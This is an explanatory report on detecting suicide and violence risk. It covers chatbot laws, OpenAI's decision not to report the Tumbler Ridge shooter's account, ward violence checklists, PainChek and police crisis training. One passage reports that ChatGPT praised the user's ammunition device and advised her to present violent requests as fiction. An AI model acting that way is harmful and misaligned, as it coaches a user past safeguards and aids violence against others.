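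### What California and New York require

Two American states now require some companies to look for suicide risk. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write and refers those users to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

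California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue.

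Both laws are aimed at chatbots that act as companions. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it could well include ChatGPT.

Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false-alarm rate, and neither requires a company to tell a friend, a relative or the police. A chatbot that showed the crisis line to everyone who mentioned a bad day could satisfy the referral duty. California's yearly count will share a weakness with the TSA's referral figures, because a rising number could mean more people in danger, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms. The count would be much more useful if companies also had clinicians read a random sample of conversations, both flagged and unflagged, and published how often the software was right.

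## A violent chat account that was not reported to police

OpenAI may report a ChatGPT user to the police when the user seems likely to harm someone else. In June 2025 its staff considered reporting a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, but the company decided against it. Eight months later the user, then 18, killed eight people, six of them children.

### From the first alarm to the shooting

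O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account for human reviewers, who judged whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the chats. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

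About a dozen OpenAI employees read the chats, which contained scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and urged the company to contact Canadian police, but its leaders decided that the chats did not meet the threshold for a report.

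The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after the police released her name.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an education assistant, and shot herself. Another 27 people were injured. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, as an officer confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

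People outside OpenAI had seen other signs. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), she had apparently made a game on Roblox, an online platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting at a mall. She had also posted about guns on Reddit. Local police had been to the family's home after she started a fire while under the influence of drugs.

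### Which steps failed

The software flagged the account of someone who went on to kill, and people read the chats. The Next Web concludes that the detection worked and that the failure came afterwards. That seems right for this account, but one correct alarm doesn't show how precise the detector is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts it flagged that month for similar chats, or how many of their owners never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, the reviewers had a much harder choice than it now appears.

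OpenAI failed both by not reporting the user and by losing track of her. The second failure may be easier to fix, because recognising a banned user who returns doesn't require judging her intentions. The ban may even have made things worse, because it left OpenAI unable to see what she did next, and any later warning signs would have been on a new account with no history.

Those later signs may have been stronger. The magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the user had made and advised her to present violent requests as fiction. If these exchanges took place on the second account, the June reviewers never saw them. A US judge has ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The passages about making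 weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now.

No one can tell from the logs whether a report would have prevented the attack. The RCMP might have visited the house and found guns, or met a teenager who said she was writing a story, or they might have filed the report and done nothing. They already knew about the fire, so a report about the violent chats would at least have given them a second warning about the same person, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, which is an admission that the company should have done so but not evidence that a report would have prevented the attack.

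### What "credible and imminent" required

OpenAI has never published a full definition of its 2025 threshold. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* summarised the rule as allowing reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary writes that the company later made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that reviewers in June 2025 looked for something close to all three.

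"Credible" and "imminent" are separate conditions. A threat is credible if the person might carry it out, and imminent if it could happen soon. The Tumbler Ridge attack was eight months away when the reviewers read the chats, so a reviewer who took "imminent" literally could have applied the condition correctly and still not reported the account to police.

| | June 2025 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
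| Standard for telling the police | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Target, means and timing | Apparently expected in the chats | Not necessarily in the chats |
| Hard cases | Company staff | Staff advised by mental health and behavioural experts |
| Canadian police | No dedicated contact | Direct points of contact promised |
| Banned users who return | A detection system that missed this user | A promise to strengthen the system |

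OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still uses both words, so the main change is in the evidence that reviewers need. Software, including classifiers and reasoning models, first flags a conversation. Trained reviewers then read it in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on. Fewer cases get a closer investigation against structured criteria, which OpenAI has not published.

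O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. But she wrote this two weeks after the shooting, when anyone reading the chats knew about it. OpenAI could test the claim by mixing those chats with others it flagged in the same month and giving them to reviewers who don't know the case.

O'Leary also writes that OpenAI worked on the new criteria "several months" before the letter, so the looser rules may have been in force before the shooting, while the company still had the banned account in its records. O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI rechecking accounts it had already banned for violence, which would have been a far smaller job than monitoring every user.

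### What a threat assessor would ask

Police forces, schools and some large employers use threat assessment to judge whether a person is moving towards an attack. Assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one, since many people who make threats never act and some attackers never threaten anyone. They ask whether the person has a grievance, a target and access to weapons, and whether they have taken steps such as buying equipment or visiting the place they might attack. Assessors treat anger or despair mainly as a reason to ask these questions.

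In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. Before most of the attacks, at least one other person knew what the attacker was considering or planning, but few attackers had threatened their targets directly. The study looked only at attackers, so it can't show how many students talk about violence and never attack anybody.

OpenAI's old threshold included target, means and timing, which are also on an assessor's list. But an assessor who doesn't know whether a teenager can get a gun asks the teenager's parents, her school or the police. OpenAI's reviewers had only the chats, and they seem to have treated missing information as a reason not to report. Nobody had all the evidence, which included the chats, the Roblox game, the posts about guns and the fire.

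This is probably the best argument for a lower threshold. Police or a school team can make inquiries that a software company can't, and a report could lead to a records check or a phone call before anyone considers a visit. But the argument depends on the report reaching people who will make those inquiries. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to contacts with law enforcement and mentions no school or health teams.

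Threat assessment can also guide how systems treat fiction. A violent story is weak evidence that its author plans to attack someone, but actually making a weapon part is a step towards having the means. A rule that ignored fictional framing would lead to reports about novelists, but excusing everything framed as fiction would miss users who adopt the frame as a disguise.

### What a lower threshold would cost

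OpenAI lists fictional, historical, political and personal reasons why people discuss violence with ChatGPT. Some users are venting about a boss or a former partner, and others have intrusive thoughts that horrify them. To see what happens to these people when the threshold drops, suppose that reviewers read 10,000 violent accounts and that 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. The figures for the two rules are invented:

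| Rule | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that concern attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Loose | 8 | 800 | 1% |
| Added by the loose rule | 4 | 780 | 0.5% |

The loose rule finds four more attackers and reports 780 more harmless people, or 195 for each extra attacker. By the decision rule for interventions, the loose rule is worth adopting if preventing an attack does more than 195 times as much good as a needless report does harm. If the police could stop only one in ten reported attacks, that threshold would rise to about 1,950 times. Many people would accept even that ratio for a school shooting, though most attacks in such a group would be less deadly.

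A needless report might cause only brief embarrassment if a trained officer phones the person, but sending armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis could get somebody killed. Officers may also arrest someone over a joke, as they did the 13-year-old in Tennessee. As with suicide alerts, people who expect to be reported may stop confiding in the chatbot.

A lower threshold also means more messages to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. If OpenAI reports more people without hiring more reviewers, each decision will get less care, and the police will also give each report less care.

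Milder responses could make this choice easier. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that the company may pause accounts when this happens repeatedly. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI has since July notified parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence. It did not send such notices in June 2025. Ending a chat does little harm to a novelist, but like the ban, it alerts only the user to the concern.

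### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users, as in late 2025, that is roughly one referral for every four million users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. We therefore can't tell from the total how far the new criteria lowered the threshold.

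OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

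His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether he had raised the subject himself, was answering a question, or was making up a story with ChatGPT. OpenAI's count includes the referral whether it saved a child's life or led to an innocent man being locked up for nearly two months.

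OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. The most useful would be how many referrals the police found justified, and how many users whom OpenAI banned but did not report later attacked someone. The second number would be hard to collect, but without it nobody can estimate how many attackers the threshold misses.

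### Lawsuits and proposed duties

No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the account. Seven families of victims sued the company in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, sued in September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The earlier suits allege that OpenAI's safety staff judged the account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them (Tech Newsday, 2026, *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*).

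British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has ever held an AI company to a duty to warn the police. California's best-known duty of this kind requires psychotherapists to try to protect anyone a patient has seriously threatened. A therapist has met the patient and usually knows who is in danger, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had a stranger's messages and perhaps no named target. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits.

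The suits also concern what the chatbot wrote. The judge who ordered the release of the logs said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI could therefore lose a case even if it wins the argument about not reporting the account to police.

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. One safety advocate told The Canadian Press that the bill's effect would depend on how the details were worked out (*Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). One crucial detail is whether the protocols must ever include calling the police. In September, British Columbia's attorney general at the time also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. Prime Minister Mark Carney then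 promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija could not establish whether he meant this bill or a new one (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. Those reports mostly concern material that a reviewer can identify by looking at it. A duty to report future violence would instead require companies to predict what a person will do. If the law punished only missed attacks, companies would have good reason to report almost everyone their software flagged.

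## Ward checklists for violence and software for pain

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge a stranger from her messages. Nurses on a psychiatric ward also have to forecast violence, but they see the same patients all day and record what those patients do next. Carers have to judge pain in people with advanced dementia who can't describe it. Researchers have tested tools for both tasks against defined outcomes, though the outcome is much firmer for violence than for pain.

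### Six behaviours on every shift

The Brøset Violence Checklist, which researchers in Norway developed for psychiatric wards, asks a nurse whether a patient is:

- confused
- irritable
- boisterous
- making verbal threats
- making physical threats
- attacking objects

Each behaviour scores 1 if present and 0 if not, and the total forecasts violence over the next 24 hours. A total of 0 usually means low risk, 1 or 2 moderate risk, and 3 or more high risk. In *The Predictive Properties of Violence Risk Instruments May Increase by Adding Items*, nurses filled in the checklist after spending about an hour with the patients on each shift.

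Irritability is an emotional signal, but threats and attacks on objects are acts that anyone on the ward can see. Under *The Brøset Violence Checklist* (Linaker, Bush Iversen and colleagues, 2000), nurses who know a patient well count only an increase in a behaviour. A man they know has been confused for years scores 0 for confusion until he gets worse.

### How often the checklist is right

*Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020) quotes a sensitivity of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. Other studies give very different figures, depending on the patients and how long the researchers tracked violence. *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients* covers the first day after admission. *Self- and Other-Directed Aggressive Behavior and Safety Measures* (Di Lorenzo, Mordenti and colleagues, 2026) counts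 aggression at any point in a stay on a ward in Modena, Italy. *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution* (Hvidhjelm and Holst, 2025) analyses 153,262 ratings of 102 offenders with intellectual disabilities in Denmark.

| Patients | Period | Score that raises an alarm | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary patients | First 24 hours | 4 or more | 83% | 10% |
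| Modena ward | Whole stay | 2 or more | 96% | 43% |
| Danish offenders | Next 24 hours | 3 or more | 16% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates performance, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for the same patients they tested it on. In Modena, 44% of the alarms were followed by aggression, but about a quarter of all stays involved aggression.

*Short-term risk assessment in the long term* pools 15 studies and gives an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen violent case scored higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The checklist's developers co-wrote the review. In the Danish institution the AUC was 0.61. Intellectual disability may change how people behave before an attack, and staff saw no provocation for about a third of the severe incidents. Hvidhjelm and Holst also excluded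 repeat scores and incidents within 24 hours to avoid counting one escalation twice, and this probably removed some cases that were easier to predict.

Staff don't always score patients accurately either. Florisse and Delespaul cite a kappa of 0.44 for agreement between raters. *Structured assessments for imminent aggression in mental health* notes that many studies never checked whether raters agreed in ordinary use. At the hospital described in *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, the patient had a score of 0 in 40 of 107 recorded injuries. Those patients may have given no warning, or a busy nurse may have entered a 0 without looking closely.

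Even on a ward, most alarms are false. In a Swiss trial of the checklist, staff recorded about one severe aggressive incident per 110 patient-days. If each incident counts as one violent day, and the checklist has 63% sensitivity and an 8% false-alarm rate, about one in 15 of its alarms would be correct. In the station, where 1 person in 10,000 is a threat, that would fall to about one in 1,270.

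### What happened when wards acted on the scores

Florisse and Delespaul cite two trials that tested whether using the scores made wards safer, one by Abderhalden's group in Switzerland (2008) and one by van de Sande's group in Rotterdam (2011). Both were cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly assigned whole wards to use the checklist or not.

The Swiss wards used an extended version of the checklist, described in *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* (Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues, 2006). It adds the nurse's overall judgement of the risk, marked on a slider, which raises the maximum score to 12. Its AUC was 0.95 among the patients used to develop it and 0.89 in a second group.

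The form also included a guide to what the scores meant. About 1 in 100 patients who scored 4 to 6 physically attacked somebody during the next shift, compared with 1 in 10 of those who scored 7 to 9 and 1 in 4 of those who scored 10 to 12. The researchers suggested that staff discuss preventive measures from a printed list once a patient's score reached 7, and that doctors and nurses meet to discuss immediate measures once it reached 10.

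Four randomly chosen wards rated every new patient twice a day for the first three days of their stay, and five control wards carried on as before. The table shows incidents per 100 patient-days in the three months before the change and the three months after.

| | Checklist wards before | Checklist wards after | Control wards before | Control wards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | 1.33 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
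| Physical attacks | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Coercive measures | 2.40 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Severe aggression fell by 41% on the checklist wards and by 15% on the control wards. Coercive measures, such as forced medication, restraint and seclusion (locking a patient alone in a room), fell by 27% on the checklist wards and rose by 10% on the control wards.

The benefit is probably real but smaller than those figures suggest. The checklist wards started out worse on all three measures, and wards tend to improve after a bad three months even without a checklist. In the second period, the two groups had almost the same rate of attacks, and the checklist wards still used more coercion. The checklist also didn't reduce the most severe incidents. Five more wards that wanted the checklist but refused randomisation improved even more, perhaps because their staff were keener.

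In Rotterdam, two of the four wards in the trial rated every patient daily for the whole stay, using the Brøset checklist and other scales. Aggressive incidents on those wards fell from 4.9 a week to 1.7, while incidents on the two control wards rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Time in seclusion fell by 45% compared with the control wards, but the number of seclusions did not change significantly, so staff were letting patients out sooner. The daily score may have shown them when a patient had calmed down. The nurses who did the ratings also recorded the incidents, so their expectations could have affected both.

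Florisse and Delespaul introduced the Rotterdam method on another Dutch ward and found no benefit when they compared the 26 weeks before the change with the 26 weeks after it. Aggression didn't fall, the average seclusion lengthened from 20.5 to 30.9 hours, and staff gave involuntary medication 86 times instead of 75, despite fewer admissions. Nurses reported doing administration at 33% of randomly chosen moments, up from 26%, and being with patients at 24%, down from 30%. They also felt more stressed and less safe. The study covered one ward and had no control group, so something else may have caused these changes. But it shows how a checklist could do harm if it takes nurses away from patients.

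Both randomised trials tested the scores together with training, advice or team discussions, so the discussions may have produced most of the effect. Researchers could test this by giving some wards the discussions and the list of measures without the scores.

### Why a ward is easier than a station

A nurse who knows how a patient behaved yesterday can tell whether he is louder than usual, which a station camera can't do. The nurse also scores threats and broken furniture, which are much closer to an assault than a scowl is. The nurse is therefore partly noticing trouble that has already started, but an hour's warning is still useful to staff who can act on it.

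The first response is usually mild. Staff can talk to the patient, set limits, watch more closely or offer medication, and a staff member who approaches a patient by mistake has usually only had an extra conversation. In Modena, talking was enough in 52% of episodes of aggression towards others, and security staff stepped in for the rest. The ward never used mechanical restraint. If one alarm in 15 is real (about 7%), that is just above the invented 5% threshold for a friendly check and far below the 33% threshold for an armed response.

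These advantages depend on how the ward responds to high scores. If a hospital secluded every patient with a high score, 14 of the 15 patients it secluded would not have become severely aggressive that day.

### Forecasts from records and wristbands

Rating every patient takes time, so researchers have tried to forecast violence from data that hospitals already collect. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of such models, in hospitals and elsewhere. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three studies had tested a model on patients from another place or period. The reviewers judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable, so they could easily have learned quirks of their own data.

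A system called PRIME is a more careful attempt. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of a large psychiatric hospital in Ontario. The network uses several days of a patient's diagnoses, medication, sleep, vital signs and past incidents to forecast whether staff will log an adverse event, such as violence or self-harm, in the next 24 hours.

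On patients from 2024, PRIME's AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a seven-item aggression checklist that the hospital's staff already used. The checklist is meant to forecast aggression, but the test also counted events such as self-harm, which gave PRIME an advantage. PRIME detected 30% of the cases among those patients, down from about 75% in earlier tests.

PRIME was also less sensitive for Black and First Nations patients (16% for each group) than for white patients (38%). Both groups made up small shares of the training data. Among patients with no earlier incidents its AUC was 0.62, so much of its accuracy probably comes from records of earlier incidents. Dolatabadi and colleagues plan a pilot but have not yet used PRIME on a ward, so nobody knows whether its forecasts would prevent incidents.

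These models still depend on nurses. PRIME's inputs include assessments that staff entered, and *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* describes a forecast of violence in schizophrenia that combines patients' histories with what nurses saw.

Sensors could remove some of that work. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* explains that changes in heart rate, movement or sweating may come before an outburst. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents* describes a study in which 20 autistic young people wore a wrist sensor. From three minutes of data, a model could forecast aggression towards others one minute ahead, with an AUC of 0.71 when everyone shared the same model and 0.84 when each person had their own. A minute is long enough to move other children away. But a personal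 model needs recordings of that person's earlier outbursts, which a station won't have for a passer-by.

### PainChek's face scan and checklist

PainChek is an app for assessing pain in people who can't describe it, mainly those with dementia. EU law classes pain as a physical state rather than an emotion, but the app analyzes faces in much the same way as emotion recognition software. In *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018) list "affective computing" among the ideas they used to design it.

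The carer points a phone or tablet at the person's face for three seconds, and the software looks for nine facial movements linked to pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The carer then goes through 33 other signs, grouped under voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign adds a point:

| Total score | Result |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | No pain |
| 7–11 | Mild |
| 12–15 | Moderate |
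| 16–42 | Severe |

The face part can add at most nine points. If the software found all nine movements and the carer ticked nothing, the score would indicate only mild pain, while the carer's answers alone could indicate severe pain. The scan may still help, since its points can move a person across a cut-off and the software doesn't depend on how observant the carer is. To measure the scan's contribution, researchers would need to compare the full score with the carer's 33 items alone, ideally among people who can still report their own pain.

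### Checking PainChek against other scales

Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, compared the PainChek app with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six signs of pain. A researcher and a nurse made 302 paired assessments of 22 care-home residents with dementia, without seeing each other's scores. Two of the app's developers, Hoti and Hughes, co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent test.

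*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) is the most useful check of the app by people outside its development team. The researchers assessed 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. At rest, PainChek scores correlated at 0.76 with the Abbey scale, much as in care homes, and at 0.53 with PAINAD, another scale scored by an observer. After patients had moved, for instance from bed to chair, the correlation with PAINAD was 0.79. The researchers concluded that the app was valid and reliable.

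Their figures also show that the three scales put patients in a broadly similar order but differ widely in how many they classify as having pain, which correlations do not reveal. At rest, PainChek indicated at least mild pain in 14% of assessments, whereas the Abbey scale indicated it in 43% of patients and PAINAD in 40%. A nurse who gave painkillers only when PainChek indicated pain would treat far fewer people than one who used either of the other scales. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth, since most of these patients could not reliably report their pain.

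Agreement between two people using the app was also weaker than it looks. When the person being assessed was at rest, the two raters chose the same category 78% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because 86% of the ratings were "no pain". Agreement on the total score was better, with a correlation of 0.71, and it improved when the researchers removed six items that require a week's knowledge of the person, which hospital staff often don't have.

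PainChek is cleared as a medical device in Australia, the UK, Canada and Singapore, and carries the European CE mark. Australia and Europe put it in Class 1, the lowest-risk class. Sampson and colleagues warn that detecting pain is not enough without guidance on managing it. A trial like the ones on psychiatric wards could test whether patients whose carers use the app get better pain relief or need fewer drugs to calm them.

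### When people supply the answers as well

Critics could object that both tools are checked only against human judgement, the same weakness as in emotion software trained on strangers' labels. This objection is much stronger for PainChek. Observers using the Abbey scale rate facial expression, sounds and body language, which PainChek also measures, so the two scores would agree to some extent even if both reflected fear or cold instead of pain. Sampson and colleagues note that observers' pain scales attribute any discomfort to pain. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* found only limited evidence for the Abbey scale.

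One result from the hospital study depends less on another scale. Moving tends to hurt people who have a painful condition, and the average PainChek score rose from 3.6 at rest to 5.3 after they moved. But moving also makes people grunt, grimace and change position for reasons other than pain. A stronger test would check whether scores fall after an effective painkiller, with raters who don't know who received it.

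Nurses on psychiatric wards also write the incident reports, but these record whether a patient hit someone, not what the patient felt. Some cases are still ambiguous, especially verbal threats, which count as both warning signs and aggression. In the Swiss trial, researchers searched the notes for 460 patient-days and found five incidents that staff hadn't reported, all minor. Staff can also make a correct warning look false by calming the patient down, so the checklist may be more accurate than measured.

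### What a station could borrow

Like the ward, a station could have its staff look for threats and attacks on objects instead of angry faces. The operator could also set a response for each level of alarm, as the Swiss wards did, and publish how many alarms at each level were followed by an assault.

A station system couldn't copy the ratings themselves, because staff can't score a change from a stranger's normal behaviour. The operator will also rarely learn whether a forecast of violence came true, since the stranger will be gone in ten minutes. PainChek depends even more on its setting, because a carer stands next to the person, holds the camera close and fills in most of the form.

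Prisons, care homes and hospital emergency departments are better candidates, because staff there can watch the same people for hours and record what they do. But a checklist could still miss most severe incidents there, as it did in the Danish institution. Staff at that institution had used the checklist since 2009 and knew the residents, who stayed for almost seven years on average, yet only about one in six of the severe incidents followed a score of 3 or more.

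## Police training for mental health crises

Nurses on a ward usually know the patient they are trying to calm, but outside hospitals the person who responds is often a police officer who has never met them, whether the call came from a neighbour, a school or a chatbot company. According to *Effectiveness of Police Crisis Intervention Training Programs* (Rogers, McNiel and Binder, 2019), American police shot dead about 1,000 people in 2018, and about a quarter of those deaths involved people with mental illness. Even a perfect detector of distress could do harm if the officers who responded to its alert made the situation worse, so it matters whether training changes what officers do.

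### The Memphis model

In September 1987 a woman in Memphis, Tennessee, called emergency services about her son, Joseph Dewayne Robinson, who was 27 and had a history of mental illness. She said he had been using cocaine, cutting himself and threatening people. Officers found him in the street, and he did not obey their orders. They said he lunged at them, and they shot him several times. The police, two universities and local campaigners then designed the Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) programme, which started in 1988. The United States had about 400 such programmes in 2008 and about 2,700 by 2019.

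The Memphis model has three parts. Officers volunteer for a 40-hour course, call handlers learn to recognise mental health calls and send the trained officers to them, and a mental health centre agrees to accept everyone those officers bring in. Some police forces have only the course.

Police trainers teach the course together with mental health professionals, people with mental illnesses and their relatives. About nine of the 40 hours are role-play. Officers practise keeping their distance, staying behind cover, taking their time, speaking calmly, listening, showing empathy and asking directly about suicide (Watson, Jackson and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing law enforcement officer skills in Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) research*).

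### What the CIT course changes

Officers who take Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) training know more about mental illness afterwards, hold less stigmatising attitudes and feel more confident. Watson and colleagues also find strong evidence that CIT connects more people with mental health services, especially where officers volunteered and the area has plenty of services. In one study, 180 officers, about half of them CIT-trained, reported on 1,063 encounters. The trained officers were more likely to go no further than talking, more likely to refer the person for treatment and less likely to make an arrest, but the two groups did not differ measurably in how often they used force.

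The College of Policing's *Crisis intervention teams (CITs)* (2020) summarises a meta-analysis by Taheri (2016), who found only eight usable studies. Overall, CIT had no statistically significant effect on arrests or force. It seemed to reduce arrests in studies that asked officers about them, but of the two studies that used official records, one found that trained officers made fewer arrests and the other found that they made more. Officers who have just learned that they should not arrest people in crisis may remember making fewer arrests, so their own accounts are a poor ground truth.

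Nemschoff (2026), in *An Evaluation of Crisis Intervention Team Training*, studied New Orleans, where 365 officers took the course between 2015 and 2022. She linked emergency calls from January 2017 to June 2023 to police reports, use-of-force reports and training dates, then compared newly trained officers with colleagues who would take the course at least a year later. This is fairer than a comparison with officers who never took it, because officers who sign up may differ from those who don't.

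Nemschoff found no effect on force or arrests. Untrained officers used force on 2.5% of mental health calls, and the estimated reduction from training was 0.07 percentage points, well within chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 11%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because she had only eight groups of trainees. The arrest estimate is even less precise. Officers arrested someone on only 0.2% of these calls, partly because the department tells them to take people in distress to a medical centre, so the data can't rule out a large change in either direction. She also found no effect on calls about violence or drugs, where officers might have used the same skills.

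Her data identify the officers first sent to a call but not those who arrived later as backup. They also depend on how dispatchers labelled each call. Dispatchers in New Orleans classed 2 to 4% of calls as mental health calls, whereas national estimates of the share related to mental health range from 21 to 38%. The definitions surely differ, but dispatchers may well have missed many crises, and the programme can't help people whose crises nobody recognises.

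In her main text, Nemschoff also reports that during 2017, officers who later took the course already used force less often than those who never took it. This is inconsistent with an appendix that runs to late 2019 and describes the future trainees as using more force. If the main text is right, a department that relies on volunteers gives the course to the officers who need it least, and a simple comparison of trained and untrained officers would overstate the course's effect by including a difference that existed before training.

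### A trial with actors

A trial now under way will measure officers' skills directly. Tundra Space's *Trial of Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) Mental Health Training for Police Officers*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 240 officers, randomly assigned to take the course or not, and a completion date of December 2027. Each officer goes through three acted scenes at the start and again after three and six months, and raters score the videos.

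In one scene, a man who hears voices paces around an office courtyard holding a pipe. He starts more than 20 feet away and never raises the pipe. He keeps pacing if the officer shouts at him to drop it, slowly puts it down if the officer asks calmly, and becomes more agitated if the officer draws a gun. In the other scenes, a woman in a manic state refuses to leave a public place, and a man who has lost his job or his relationship seems suicidal.

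Using actors lets the researchers control what every officer faces, which nobody can do on real calls. But the actor with the pipe puts it down for a calm officer because the researchers wrote the part that way, so the trial can show whether the course teaches the skills but not whether the skills calm real people. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they are not measuring performance in the field, and that police culture may discourage officers from using what they learn.

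### Three forces that trained their officers in turn

General conflict training, which is for all front-line officers rather than volunteer specialists, has stronger evidence behind it. The best-studied course is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), from the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation. It covers encounters with people who are behaving erratically and are either unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, officers practise recognising a crisis and listening in order to understand. They also learn to take a "tactical pause" to make or revise a plan, and to use time and position to keep a "reactionary gap" between themselves and the person.

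Researchers use a stepped-wedge design to test such courses without leaving any officers permanently untrained. Every group eventually takes the course, ideally in random order, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose use of force falls by 25% in the trained districts and by 10% in the waiting ones over the same months. Force in the trained districts is then 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83, times the level expected without the course, so the course reduced force by an estimated 17%.

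A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading in Louisville, Kentucky, because force there had already fallen from about 51 people a month to about 40 after the police changed their rules in 2015. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, used this model for each district and month:

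log(expected number of people subjected to force) = district effect + month effect + β × trained

Here "trained" is 1 once the district has had the course and 0 before. The district effect accounts for districts where force is always more common, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect the whole city at once. The course multiplies the expected number by e^β. In Louisville β was −0.329, so the expected number fell by 28.1% (e^−0.329 = 0.719). The margin of error for that fall runs from about 8% to 44%.

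Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, repeated the test in Indianapolis. The police there were short of officers and money, so they cut the course to eight hours and dropped the role-play.

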